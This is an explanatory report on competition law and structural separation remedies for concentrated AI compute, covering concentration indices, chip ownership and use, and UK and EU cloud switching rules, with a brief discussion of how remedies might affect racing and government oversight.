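# Antitrust and structural separation remedies for concentrated AI compute, and their effects on safety

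## The supply of AI compute and the tools of competition law

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. A few companies own most of it, and several of them also build models or hold shares in the labs that do. Governments use competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, against firms with too much power over a market. Regulators and legal scholars in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have considered applying it to compute. The remedies under discussion range from making it cheaper to leave a cloud provider to banning cloud companies from owning model developers.

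Legislators wrote these rules with prices, quality and innovation in mind. Applying them to AI compute could also affect how many organisations can build the most capable models, how quickly they do so and how easily a government can monitor them. Choosing a remedy is therefore partly a decision about safety, even if the competition authority doesn't see it that way.

### From chip-making machines to a chatbot

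OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, for example, is an application, the part a customer sees. Its answers come from a model in OpenAI's GPT series. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained those models largely on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centres.

Nvidia designs chips but relies on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make them. TSMC in turn relies on photolithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that only ASML, a Dutch company, sold the machines needed for the smallest chips, at up to $200 million each. Apart from TSMC, only Samsung could make such chips. Nvidia's graphics processing units were first developed for drawing images, which, like training a model, requires many small calculations at the same time.

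The finished chips go into data centres, where most AI developers rent them. Cloud computing is the business of renting out machines in data centres, together with the storage, networks and software around them. The three largest sellers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, often called hyperscalers. A frontier lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable models, needs a very large number of chips working together. It can be a frontier compute holder (an organisation that controls enough compute to train such a model) without owning any chips.

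Training produces a model, which is essentially a very large set of numbers. The lab can use the model in its own application, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It can also sell other companies access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send the model questions and receive answers. Thousands of startups build on models this way. Each depends on every earlier stage of the supply chain, so a refusal to supply at any stage eventually affects users.

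### Few rivals at a stage, one owner at several

Economists distinguish two ways in which such a chain can be concentrated. Horizontal concentration means that few firms compete at one stage. ASML is the extreme case. Cloud is less concentrated, and *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) likens the top three firms' share to that of the top three US airlines. Some causes are economic. Chips are scarce and expensive, data centres need a great deal of power and water, and large operators build more cheaply than small ones.

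Vertical integration means that one company owns several stages of a supply chain. Google, for example, designs AI chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and puts Gemini into its search engine. This arrangement is fairly new for a technology boom. During the dot-com years, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, the telecommunications companies that laid the networks and the internet companies that used them were in separate sectors, though both were betting on the same growth.

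Integration is often harmless and can save money. It becomes a problem when the integrated company also sells an input to its rivals. Amazon rents compute to Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. By Ramzanali's 2025 figures, it had also invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and it sells its own Nova models. Amazon is therefore Anthropic's supplier, investor and competitor. Google had the same three roles, with a stake of about 14 percent in Anthropic. Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI.

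If a cloud company has too few chips to supply its own model team, a lab in which it holds shares, and a startup with no connection to it, the startup will probably wait longest. Ramzanali cites an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) which found that one hyperscaler had given a startup lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve a large AI partner. The inquiry also found preferential prices for business partners.

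However, a cloud company with a stake in a lab gains when the lab does well, so it has a reason to supply the lab as well as to fear it. The customer with the most to worry about may be one in which no hyperscaler has invested.

### Three kinds of legal power

The oldest of these powers lets an authority act against a firm that already dominates a market and misuses its position. In the US, section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids monopolization, but size alone is not illegal. The plaintiff must define a market and show that the defendant has monopoly power in it and gained or kept that power by shutting rivals out rather than by having a better product. The Justice Department, the FTC, states and injured companies can bring these cases, and a court decides both liability and remedy. In the EU, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids the abuse of a dominant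 position. The European Commission investigates, rules and imposes fines, and the firm can appeal to the EU's courts. The UK's Competition Act 1998 contains a nearly identical rule, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces.

American courts have made it hard to prove the kind of misconduct that people fear from cloud companies. A cloud company could charge an outside lab so much for compute that the lab cannot match the price of the cloud company's own model, which lawyers call a price squeeze. Internet providers made that complaint against AT&T, which charged them a high price for wholesale lines and its own retail customers a low price for service. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint in 2009, reasoning that AT&T had no duty to sell to the providers wholesale and therefore no duty to leave them a margin. Narechania and Sitaraman found similar obstacles elsewhere. A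 plaintiff who alleges predatory pricing (selling at a loss to drive out a rival) must show that the defendant could likely earn the losses back later. And the Court has never accepted the essential-facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist must give rivals reasonable access to something they cannot feasibly build for themselves. European courts, by contrast, treat a price squeeze by a dominant firm as an abuse in its own right.

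Merger review is based on a prediction of a deal's effects, so it does not require wrongdoing. Under the US Clayton Act, the agencies must persuade a court that a deal may substantially lessen competition. The European Commission can prohibit a merger itself if it finds that the deal would significantly impede effective competition, and the CMA can do so if it finds a substantial lessening of competition. But an authority can only review deals within its jurisdiction, and AI deals often fall outside it. The EU normally reviews a purchase only if at least two of the firms each have EU turnover above €250 million. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, notes that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that Nvidia agreed to buy for almost $13 billion, has annual revenue of only $150 million. A company can also get much of what it wants from another firm without buying it. In 2025 Google paid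 $2.4 billion for key staff and technology from Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software, and another firm bought what was left.

The newest power sets rules in advance for firms that an authority has designated. The authority must show that a firm fits the definition, but doesn't have to prove misconduct. The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to gatekeepers, large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers, and gives each one a list of duties for a named service. A firm usually qualifies by passing numerical thresholds for size and users. The European Commission can also designate a firm below the thresholds if its service is an important gateway, and it took that preliminary view of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). The decision was still in draft in early October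 2026, according to *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026). In the UK, the CMA can give strategic market status to a firm with substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in a digital activity, and then write rules specific to that firm. The US has no general equivalent. Congress did not pass the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a 2022 bill that would have let the FTC and the Justice Department designate platforms and stop them favouring their own products.

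People who want more competition in AI disagree sharply about whether to wait for misconduct. In the September 2025 speech *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, compared regulation to a sledgehammer and antitrust to a scalpel. Slater argued that rules for a whole industry fix its direction too early, and that only incumbents can afford to comply. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that court cases take years and deal with one firm at a time, while the market settles into a structure that no judge can undo. Slater's main example somewhat supports their side. Slater praised the remedies that a court imposed on Google in September 2025 for monopolizing internet search, but also said the monopoly had lasted more than a decade. If a remedy took that long in AI, the industry would have changed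 greatly before it took effect.

### The ladder of remedies

Lawyers distinguish conduct remedies, which change how a firm behaves, from structural remedies, which change what it owns. The proposals for AI compute can be roughly ranked by how heavily they intervene.

Switching rules are the mildest remedy. Cloud companies charge customers egress fees to move data out, but no separate fee to move it in. A rule can cap or abolish egress fees, and it can require a provider to let its services work with a competitor's. Such rules cost the hyperscalers little and may not help many customers leave, because those who switch still have to retrain staff and rewrite software, and very large datasets take a long time to move whatever the fee.

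An authority could also limit deals between cloud companies and labs. It might strike out an exclusivity clause, cap a shareholding or bar the investor from seeing certain information. A regulator would look first at terms like the one in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which for several years required OpenAI to develop its models only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

A neutrality duty goes further, because it governs everyday dealings with every customer. The provider must treat similar customers alike in access, price, speed and quality, and must not favor its own products. Ramzanali and Rajan would impose the duty on model developers, citing the case of Windsurf. In June 2025, after press reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic gave the company less than a week's notice that it was ending direct access to some Claude models. Anthropic cited the need to save capacity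 for lasting partnerships, and one of its founders remarked that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The proposed rule would have forbidden the cutoff. It has exceptions for unlawful activity, for the AI efforts of adversarial nations and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks. A lab that wanted to refuse a customer for being careless about safety would have to show that one of these exceptions applied, or convince a regulator that the refusal was reasonable.

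Structural separation, the strongest remedy, bars one company from owning both cloud infrastructure and AI models. It may require divestiture, the forced sale or spin-off of a business or a shareholding. Narechania and Sitaraman cite an American precedent, the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped railways from carrying the goods of companies in which they held a stake, so that they would have no reason to favour some shippers over others. They prefer separation to neutrality largely because it is easier to police. A regulator can see whether a company owns a model developer much more easily than whether it quietly put a rival's job at the back of the queue. They would still keep a neutrality duty, because a separated cloud company could overcharge a lab or turn it away. The American Action Forum's *Dark Clouds Ahead* opposes separation, arguing that the present structure lowers costs for cloud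 customers and that regulators should use existing antitrust law against specific bad practices.

The ladder ranks remedies by how much they interfere with a company, which is a poor guide to their effect on the market. A strict neutrality duty that a regulator enforced might change the market more than a separation with broad exemptions.

### What people expect remedies to do to safety

One prediction is that remedies would disperse a dangerous kind of power. If three or four companies decide who may train a frontier model, their unelected executives hold a veto over a technology that could reshape the economy and the state. Narechania and Sitaraman worry about such political influence, and about resilience, since the failure of one supplier can take down everything built on it. They also expect that customers with a real choice could reward models that are less biased or protect privacy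 better. Customers might also pay for safety, if they could tell which models were safer.

The opposite prediction is that remedies would add competitors and speed up all of them. Racing here means developing AI faster than the developers would jointly choose, because each fears that another will get there first. A lab with a comfortable lead can spend three more months on testing, but it may feel unable to if five rivals are close behind, and cheaper access to compute can help rivals catch up. Slater's speech ends by praising the way rivals push each other to win races. People who fear racing agree that competition has this effect, which is why it worries them.

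They also worry about oversight. A government that wants to know who is training which models can ask a handful of cloud companies, and this gets harder as the number of owners grows. Narechania and Sitaraman also see a use for such bottlenecks, and suggest that holding cloud or model providers liable for misuse, or licensing their users, could keep AI away from bad actors. Ramzanali's plan for separating cloud from models would also require cloud companies to know who their customers are. So breaking up ownership need not mean giving up inspection, although someone would have to write the inspection rules at the same time.

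Both predictions assume that a remedy has a large effect, but the size of the effect depends on the remedy. Lower egress fees would let a lab that already has money switch cloud providers, but would not add any chips. A neutrality duty could move scarce chips from a favoured lab to a startup, which might add a frontier developer or only many small applications. Separating Google's cloud from Gemini would not immediately change the number of frontier labs, but Gemini's developer would have to rent its compute like everyone else, and Google's cloud business would lose its main reason to withhold chips from Gemini's rivals.

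## Measuring who holds AI compute

Before choosing a remedy, an authority needs to know which stage of the supply chain is concentrated and which companies account for the concentration. The answer depends on what the authority measures. Amazon ranks first by cloud revenue, Google by chips owned, and OpenAI probably by chips used. Meta owns more than a tenth of the world's AI chips but has no share of the cloud market.

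### The concentration index

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or concentration index for short. It is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopolist's 100 percent market share gives an index of 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms give 10 × 10² = 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index.

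According to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), Amazon took 29 percent of business spending on cloud infrastructure worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. The squares of these three shares add up to 1,410 (841 + 400 + 169), about the same total as a market split equally among seven firms.

This sum leaves out the smaller firms, which together had about 38 percent of the market. None had more than about 4 percent, and a firm with a share s of 4 or less adds at most 4 × s to the index, so all of them combined add at most 4 × 38 = 152. The full index was therefore between 1,410 and about 1,560.

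The US agencies call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. Under the Department of Justice guidelines, they presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. A merger of firms with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. If Amazon had bought Google's cloud business in 2025, the index would have risen by 754 points to at least 2,164, and the presumption would have applied. If Google had bought a rival with a 4 percent share, the index would have risen by 104 points but stayed below 1,800. The threshold for a highly concentrated market was 2,500 until 2023, and the law firm Vedder reports that both agencies have kept the 1,800 threshold under the Trump administration.

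The threshold is a test for mergers, so a high index does not show that anyone has broken the law. The index also counts only rivals at a single stage of the supply chain, so it does not measure vertical integration. It would stay the same if a rule forced Amazon to sell its stake in Anthropic.

The cloud market had become slightly less concentrated by the third quarter of 2026. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Synergy's newer shares as 26 percent for Amazon, 19 for Microsoft and 16 for Google, and the squares of these shares add up to 1,293. Oracle and Alibaba had 4 percent each, SpaceX (which bought Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, earlier in the year) had 3, and Anthropic, CoreWeave (which rents out AI chips) and Salesforce had 2 each. Adding their squares brings the total to 1,346. Amazon lost share even though its cloud revenue grew by 39 percent, because the whole market grew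 by 55 percent.

### From models back to machines

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the same index for other stages of the supply chain, using figures available in July 2026, and labeled each result by the quality of its data, from official counts down to rough substitutes. As in the first cloud calculation above, Akimitsu squared only the shares of firms named in the sources, so the results are minimums.

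| Stage | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Lithography for the smallest chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

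High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. Packaging joins the memory and the processor into a working unit. The index for packaging is the square of TSMC's 90 percent share, or 8,100 points. Akimitsu has no full index for AI chips, but the leading supplier's 86 percent share alone would contribute 7,396 points.

The figure for models is the weakest of these. It comes from one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. Chinese models whose weights anyone can download received about 66 percent of that traffic. The data excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so it probably understates the largest American labs' share of use.

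Akimitsu also counted the frontier models that each organisation released, which gives an index of about 490 for 2025. Grouping the models by country gives a much higher index, which rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 figure rests on only 23 models released by July. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American organisations released 68. There are many developers, but most of them are in China or the United States, and splitting up an American company would not change that.

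Akimitsu concludes that merger review can shape cloud computing and AI models but cannot reach the most concentrated inputs. Many of the firms and refineries are abroad or under state control, and no authority can create a second maker of ASML's machines by order. Akimitsu would leave those stages to export controls and state support for new capacity. This seems right about merger review, which can stop a firm from buying more market power but can't undo power it gained without acquisitions. It is too broad as a claim about all antitrust law, because Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is an American company and the law also covers misuse of dominance.

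### What cloud revenue misses

Akimitsu labels cloud revenue a "proxy", the lowest of the four grades, because it stands in for installed computing capacity. It is an even worse measure of AI compute, because most of the cloud business grew up around storage, databases and ordinary software, and a company can be strong in those without having many AI chips. The mix is also changing quickly. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) reports that spending on cloud services specific to generative AI was growing by 165 percent a year in the second quarter of 2026, against 43 percent for the market as a whole.

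Cloud revenue also counts only the computing a company sells to others. Meta has no cloud division and uses its data centres itself, so its chips earn no cloud revenue. Google keeps roughly half of its AI computing for its own use, and cloud revenue leaves out that half too.

Market shares based on cloud spending may count some chips twice. Anthropic entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud companies in the third quarter of 2026, although it has rented nearly all of its compute. A customer pays Anthropic to use Claude, and Anthropic pays Amazon or Google for the chips that run it. If both payments count as cloud spending, the same chips add to the market shares of both Anthropic and the company that rents them out.

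### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The research organisation Epoch AI has tried to count the chips directly. Its *AI Chip Owners* converts different kinds of chip into H100-equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia chip, by comparing the highest number of simple 8-bit calculations each can perform per second. One of Google's seventh-generation chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The unit doesn't account for differences in memory and networking, so two fleets with the same H100-equivalent total may not be equally good for training.

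Companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned over 70 percent of this, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Ownership therefore became more concentrated while the three big cloud companies' share of revenue hardly moved.

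Ownership does not show who trains the models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) has separate estimates of the compute that five American labs use for research, training and serving customers. The table compares these estimates with the other two measures and gives 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Company | Cloud revenue share, third quarter of 2026 | Chips owned, end of 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents, share of world total) | Chips its frontier lab used, December 2025 (millions) |
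|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 16% | about 5 (25%) | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Microsoft | 19% | just under 3.5 (17%) | no estimate |
| Amazon | 26% | about 2.5 (12%) | no estimate |
| Meta | none | about 2.3 (11%) | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| Oracle | 4% | just over 1 (5%) | no frontier lab |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 3% | about 0.55 (3%) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |
| OpenAI | about 1% | very few | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Anthropic | 2% | very few | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |

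The ownership shares in the table give an index of roughly 1,200, close to the 1,346 for cloud revenue. But Google moves from third by revenue to first by ownership, and Amazon drops from first to third. An authority that looked only at the index would miss this difference and might aim its remedy at the wrong company.

Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute the large labs use are firmest for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI worked out how many chips that much electricity could run. For Google and Meta, it had to guess how the parent company divides its chips. Google has said that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business. The rest serves both its lab, Google DeepMind, and products such as the systems that recommend content and choose advertisements. The ranges for OpenAI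 and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been using more compute.

Together the five labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that between 12 and 16 million were in operation at the time, so the labs used between 38 and 51 percent. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and image and video generators, among other things.

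The index depends on whether those other chips belong to the same market. If they do, and 16 million is the right total, the five labs' shares contribute only about 330 points to the index. If the market consists of the five labs alone, the index is about 2,200, well above the American threshold. Akimitsu argues that a market should end where buyers can no longer easily substitute one thing for another. For a frontier lab, the market probably excludes scattered small clusters, which can answer users' questions but are poorly suited to a large training run. It might include a big data centre that Meta now uses for advertising, if Meta were willing to rent it out.

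Neither column of chips shows which labs depend on which cloud companies. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google. An authority worried that a cloud company might cut off a competing lab needs these pairings more than any index. It should ask what share of a lab's compute comes from each supplier and how quickly the lab could replace that compute.

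### How many frontier compute holders are there?

There is no agreed figure for how much compute makes an organisation a frontier compute holder. One possible cutoff is half a million H100-equivalents, a little less than what the smallest of the five labs used.

At least six companies pass the threshold by ownership: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. Five pass it by use: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX. Only Google, Meta and SpaceX pass by both measures, so the count is three if a company must meet both definitions and eight if either is enough.

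Doubling the cutoff to one million leaves five owners and three users. Meta's lab drops out because its central estimate is 996,000, which is 0.4 percent below the cutoff, and that estimate could easily be wrong by a third. Such an error could change the count of users, so it would be unwise to base a legal duty on that count.

The two definitions are useful for different purposes. Owners can refuse to supply a lab, and a government that wanted to inspect training runs would probably start with them. Users decide what to train and how fast, so they are the ones to count when judging whether a remedy would add competitors to a race. If chips changed owners but the same labs kept renting them, the number of competitors would stay the same.

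The list of users is probably too short. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only the largest American developers so far, and Epoch AI does not know how much compute Microsoft and Amazon give their own labs. The omission of Chinese labs is more serious. Chinese organisations released nearly half of the frontier models in Akimitsu's 2025 sample, while Chinese companies owned only about 5 percent of the chips. Even allowing for chips that the ownership figure misses, this suggests that a lab can train a model near the frontier with far fewer than half a million H100-equivalents.

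### Leases, deliveries and Chinese holdings

Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the company that rents them out, which makes more sense for hourly customers, who can leave at short notice, than for long leases of whole sites. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX remains the owner, but if the contract prevents it from taking the chips back early, Anthropic controls them for most practical purposes. To find out, an authority would have to read the contract, especially its terms on length, termination and priority when chips are short.

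Ownership can also be unclear. Outside investors own part of some data centres through joint ventures, and Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally and warns against using its figures to value a company's assets. For Nvidia's chips, it has to combine Nvidia's financial statements with analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the five big buyers accounted for around half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips from 2023 to 2025.

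Chips that a company has bought are not always running. Ownership data are mostly based on chip makers' revenue. Chip makers may record that revenue when a chip reaches the server manufacturer, before it reaches a data centre, and installation can then take weeks or months. This lag explains the gap between the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and the 12 to 16 million in operation. Orders for future delivery take even longer to become usable compute, and a company's announced plans are a poor basis for estimating its market share.

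Shares also go out of date quickly. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and OpenAI's roughly quadrupled. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. By December 2026 the figures in the table were a year old, so a remedy based on them might no longer fit the market.

Epoch AI groups all Chinese companies together, so its 5 percent figure for China does not show whether any one of them holds a significant share. The first version also left out chips smuggled past American export controls, which one estimate cited by Epoch AI put at over 100,000 in 2024. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that it added smuggled Nvidia chips on April 30. Two weeks earlier, it had removed about a million H100-equivalents from the world total, roughly its whole estimate for China, after finding a mistake in how it handled Oracle's chips.

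Chinese companies also rent compute in other countries. The ownership data list those chips under the foreign cloud company, and the usage data do not yet cover Chinese labs, so the chips do not appear as Chinese in either dataset.

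## Making it easier to switch cloud provider

A cloud company's power over a customer depends on how easily that customer can leave. A business can refuse a price rise from Amazon if it could move to Google next month, but probably not if it would first have to spend two years rewriting its software. Market shares don't show how hard it is to switch, so authorities have to study that separately. British and European authorities have been trying to make switching easier since 2022.

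### What keeps customers in place

The best-known barrier is the egress fee, which a provider charges for moving data out of its cloud. Customers pay it once when they leave, but a customer that keeps its records on Amazon's cloud and analyses them on Google's pays it every month because data keeps moving between the two. Banning the fee only for departing customers would not help those that use several providers at once (known as multi-cloud), but capping it at the provider's cost of transferring the data would.

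Technical incompatibility is harder to remove. Each provider has its own databases, security controls and management tools, so software that relies on Amazon's often needs changes to run on Microsoft's. Kirkwood (2026), in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, reports that the French provider OVHcloud considers these differences the most important obstacle to switching, because customers need so many resources to overcome them. The usual remedy is to make providers publish their interfaces and adopt common standards. But a standard can only cover features that several providers offer, and customers often choose a cloud for a feature that no other provider has.

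The third barrier is the price of software licences. Many companies depend on Microsoft programs, such as its database software, that can also run on rival clouds. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) describes how Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much more for some of these programs than it charges customers of its own cloud, Azure. Suppose Azure customers pay $100 a month for a program and Amazon pays $150 for the right to offer it. Amazon must then rent out the machine for $50 less than Microsoft does to match the total price. This is close to the price squeeze that the US Supreme Court declined to condemn in the AT&T case. A regulator could impose a narrow neutrality duty that requires Microsoft to charge the same price whichever cloud runs the program.

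### The British investigation

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began a study of the cloud market on 6 October 2022. Its main concerns were egress fees and the work customers had to do to make their data and applications run on a different cloud, according to Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti-trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*. Ofcom referred the market to the CMA on 5 October 2023. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* records that a four-member inquiry group took the case, published provisional findings in January 2025 and gave its final decision on 31 July 2025, after a four-month extension.

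The inquiry group concluded that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power. Each had up to 40 percent of British customers' spending on cloud services, and Google was a distant third. If both shares were 40 percent, these two companies alone would contribute 3,200 points to the concentration index, more than twice the 1,346 for the world market in 2026. A British authority therefore has stronger grounds for concern than the worldwide figures suggest. The group found that all three barriers limited customers' choice, and that the cost of building data centres deterred new competitors, which rules on switching cannot fix.

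A CMA market investigation can end with binding orders, but Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* stresses that the group proposed no remedies under those powers. Instead, the group recommended that the CMA prioritize investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft should have strategic market status in cloud services, so a second investigation had to start before anyone was required to change anything.

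On 31 March 2026, the CMA's board announced that it had instead accepted voluntary changes from both companies on egress fees and interoperability, and would investigate only Microsoft's business software for strategic market status. The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, who had worked for Amazon, took no part in the decision.

Amazon and Microsoft both promised to charge British customers no egress fee for switching, even if the customer moved only one service, and to allow at least 180 days for the move. Both would also lower their fees for multi-cloud transfers. According to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, they capped these fees at cost. They would connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. They would also extend to the UK any steps they took in the EU to support common standards, and give customers and competitors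 a clear way to ask for technical information.

Some of this was not new, since Microsoft had already abolished egress fees worldwide for customers who were switching clouds. As The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword* explains, Microsoft's British terms extended this to customers who dropped a single Azure service and to data sent over Microsoft's own premium network. Amazon put its offer into an addendum to its UK contract terms. A customer could perhaps enforce the addendum as a contract, but the CMA can't fine Amazon for breaking it. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2026) describes both companies' actions as non-binding.

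The companies presented the changes as a full response. Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) said the changes addressed the issues the CMA had raised. The CMA did not entirely agree. It said the effect on customers' choice remained to be seen, customers still needed easier ways to manage applications across clouds, and it had found no material progress on Microsoft's licensing. The licensing problem was one reason for the new case against Microsoft.

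Competitors were divided. In ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*, Nicky Stewart of the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group whose members include Google, wanted swift action if the two companies failed to deliver. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud provider Civo, said that voluntary arrangements would have no real impact. Both speak for companies that would gain from stricter rules. Kirkwood reports a more general objection from The Balanced Economy, a non-profit, that voluntary commitments tend to be vague and hard to enforce. This objection applies to some promises more than others. Customers can check their invoices to see whether Amazon charged an egress fee, but it is much harder to tell whether Microsoft answered a rival's technical request properly.

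The CMA defends voluntary commitments as the fastest way to help customers, and it can still open the formal cases if the commitments fail. Kirkwood gives that argument some weight, since the investigation had already taken three years. The argument would be stronger if the CMA had said in advance what would count as failure.

In its 16 October update on the commitments, the CMA described the steps Amazon and Microsoft had taken and said they could do more, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). On 19 November it asked cloud developers for evidence about identity and access management (the software that controls who may use which data and machines) and Kubernetes (a widely used program for running applications across many machines). Either can tie an application to one provider, so the questions suggest that the CMA now sees incompatibility as a bigger problem than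 fees.

Also on 16 October, the CMA proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software. The case covers programs such as Windows, Word, Excel and Teams. When the CMA opened the investigation in May, it said these programs had more than 15 million commercial users in the UK. The deadline for a final decision is 13 February 2027, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026). A designation would not itself lower any price, because the CMA would still have to write a licensing requirement and consult on it.

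### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, sets general rules for switching. A provider cannot demand more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. The move should then normally take no more than 30 days, or up to seven months if the provider can show that 30 days is technically impossible. After the move, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data.

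The Act also deals with incompatibility. A provider of basic infrastructure (rented machines, storage and networks) must take all reasonable measures to help a departing customer reach "functional equivalence", meaning that the new service should give comparable results from the same inputs for the features both services share. The old provider doesn't have to rebuild its special features on a competitor's cloud. Providers of more elaborate services, such as managed databases, have a lighter duty, even though customers find these services hardest to replace. These providers mainly have to offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a usable format.

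Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge customers for the direct costs of a switch. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) explains that after that date it cannot bill for any work the law requires it to do, including transferring data to a competitor or to the customer's own machines. The customer still pays for its own engineers. *What the Data Act Actually Changes on 12 January 2027* (Stevens, 2026) examines the article that lets providers keep charging multi-cloud customers for regular transfers, although only at cost. The Act's definition of switching charges also excludes early termination penalties. A customer that has committed to spend a fixed sum over five years may therefore be able to move its data for free but still owe a penalty for ending the contract.

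In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen some of these duties in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Providers of services tailored to a particular customer would be exempt from most of the switching rules for contracts signed by 12 September 2025, and smaller providers would get similar relief. The proposal kept the ban on switching charges and did not exempt basic infrastructure, so it would make little difference to anyone who rents AI chips.

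The large providers dropped their exit fees before the law required it. Google did so worldwide in January 2024, and Amazon and Microsoft followed within about two months. In 2025 Google made multi-cloud transfers free for customers in the EU and the UK, while Amazon and Microsoft offered reduced rates. Giving up the fees so early and so widely suggests that they were not worth much to the companies. The companies may also have expected incompatibility to keep most customers from leaving anyway.

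### Gatekeeper status for Amazon and Microsoft

The Data Act does not address an important kind of lock-in that arises because Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell cloud services together with a wide range of connected products. A customer that uses many of these products finds it hard to move any one of them to another provider. Kirkwood suggests that the Digital Markets Act could address this problem. On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened two investigations under that Act into whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Azure should count as gatekeepers. The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) also announced a third, into whether the Act's existing duties suit cloud computing.

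Neither AWS nor Azure meets the numerical thresholds, which include 45 million monthly end users in the EU. That number makes sense for an app store but not for a service that companies buy. In its preliminary view of 25 June 2026, the European Commission instead pointed to the two clouds' long-standing lead and their customers' high switching costs. It said that their capacity and investment seemed to have outpaced their competitors', that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive in customers' choice of cloud, and that AWS and Azure appeared to keep much of the new demand within their own ecosystems. The case is therefore partly about AI, although the Commission has not proposed any rule on who may use AI chips.

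If designated, Amazon and Microsoft would have to let customers move their data and let rival services work with their clouds, and they could not favour their own products. They would have six months to comply. According to Stan, the maximum fine is 10 percent of worldwide sales, or 20 percent for repeat breaches. The Commission has already used these powers to fine Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million.

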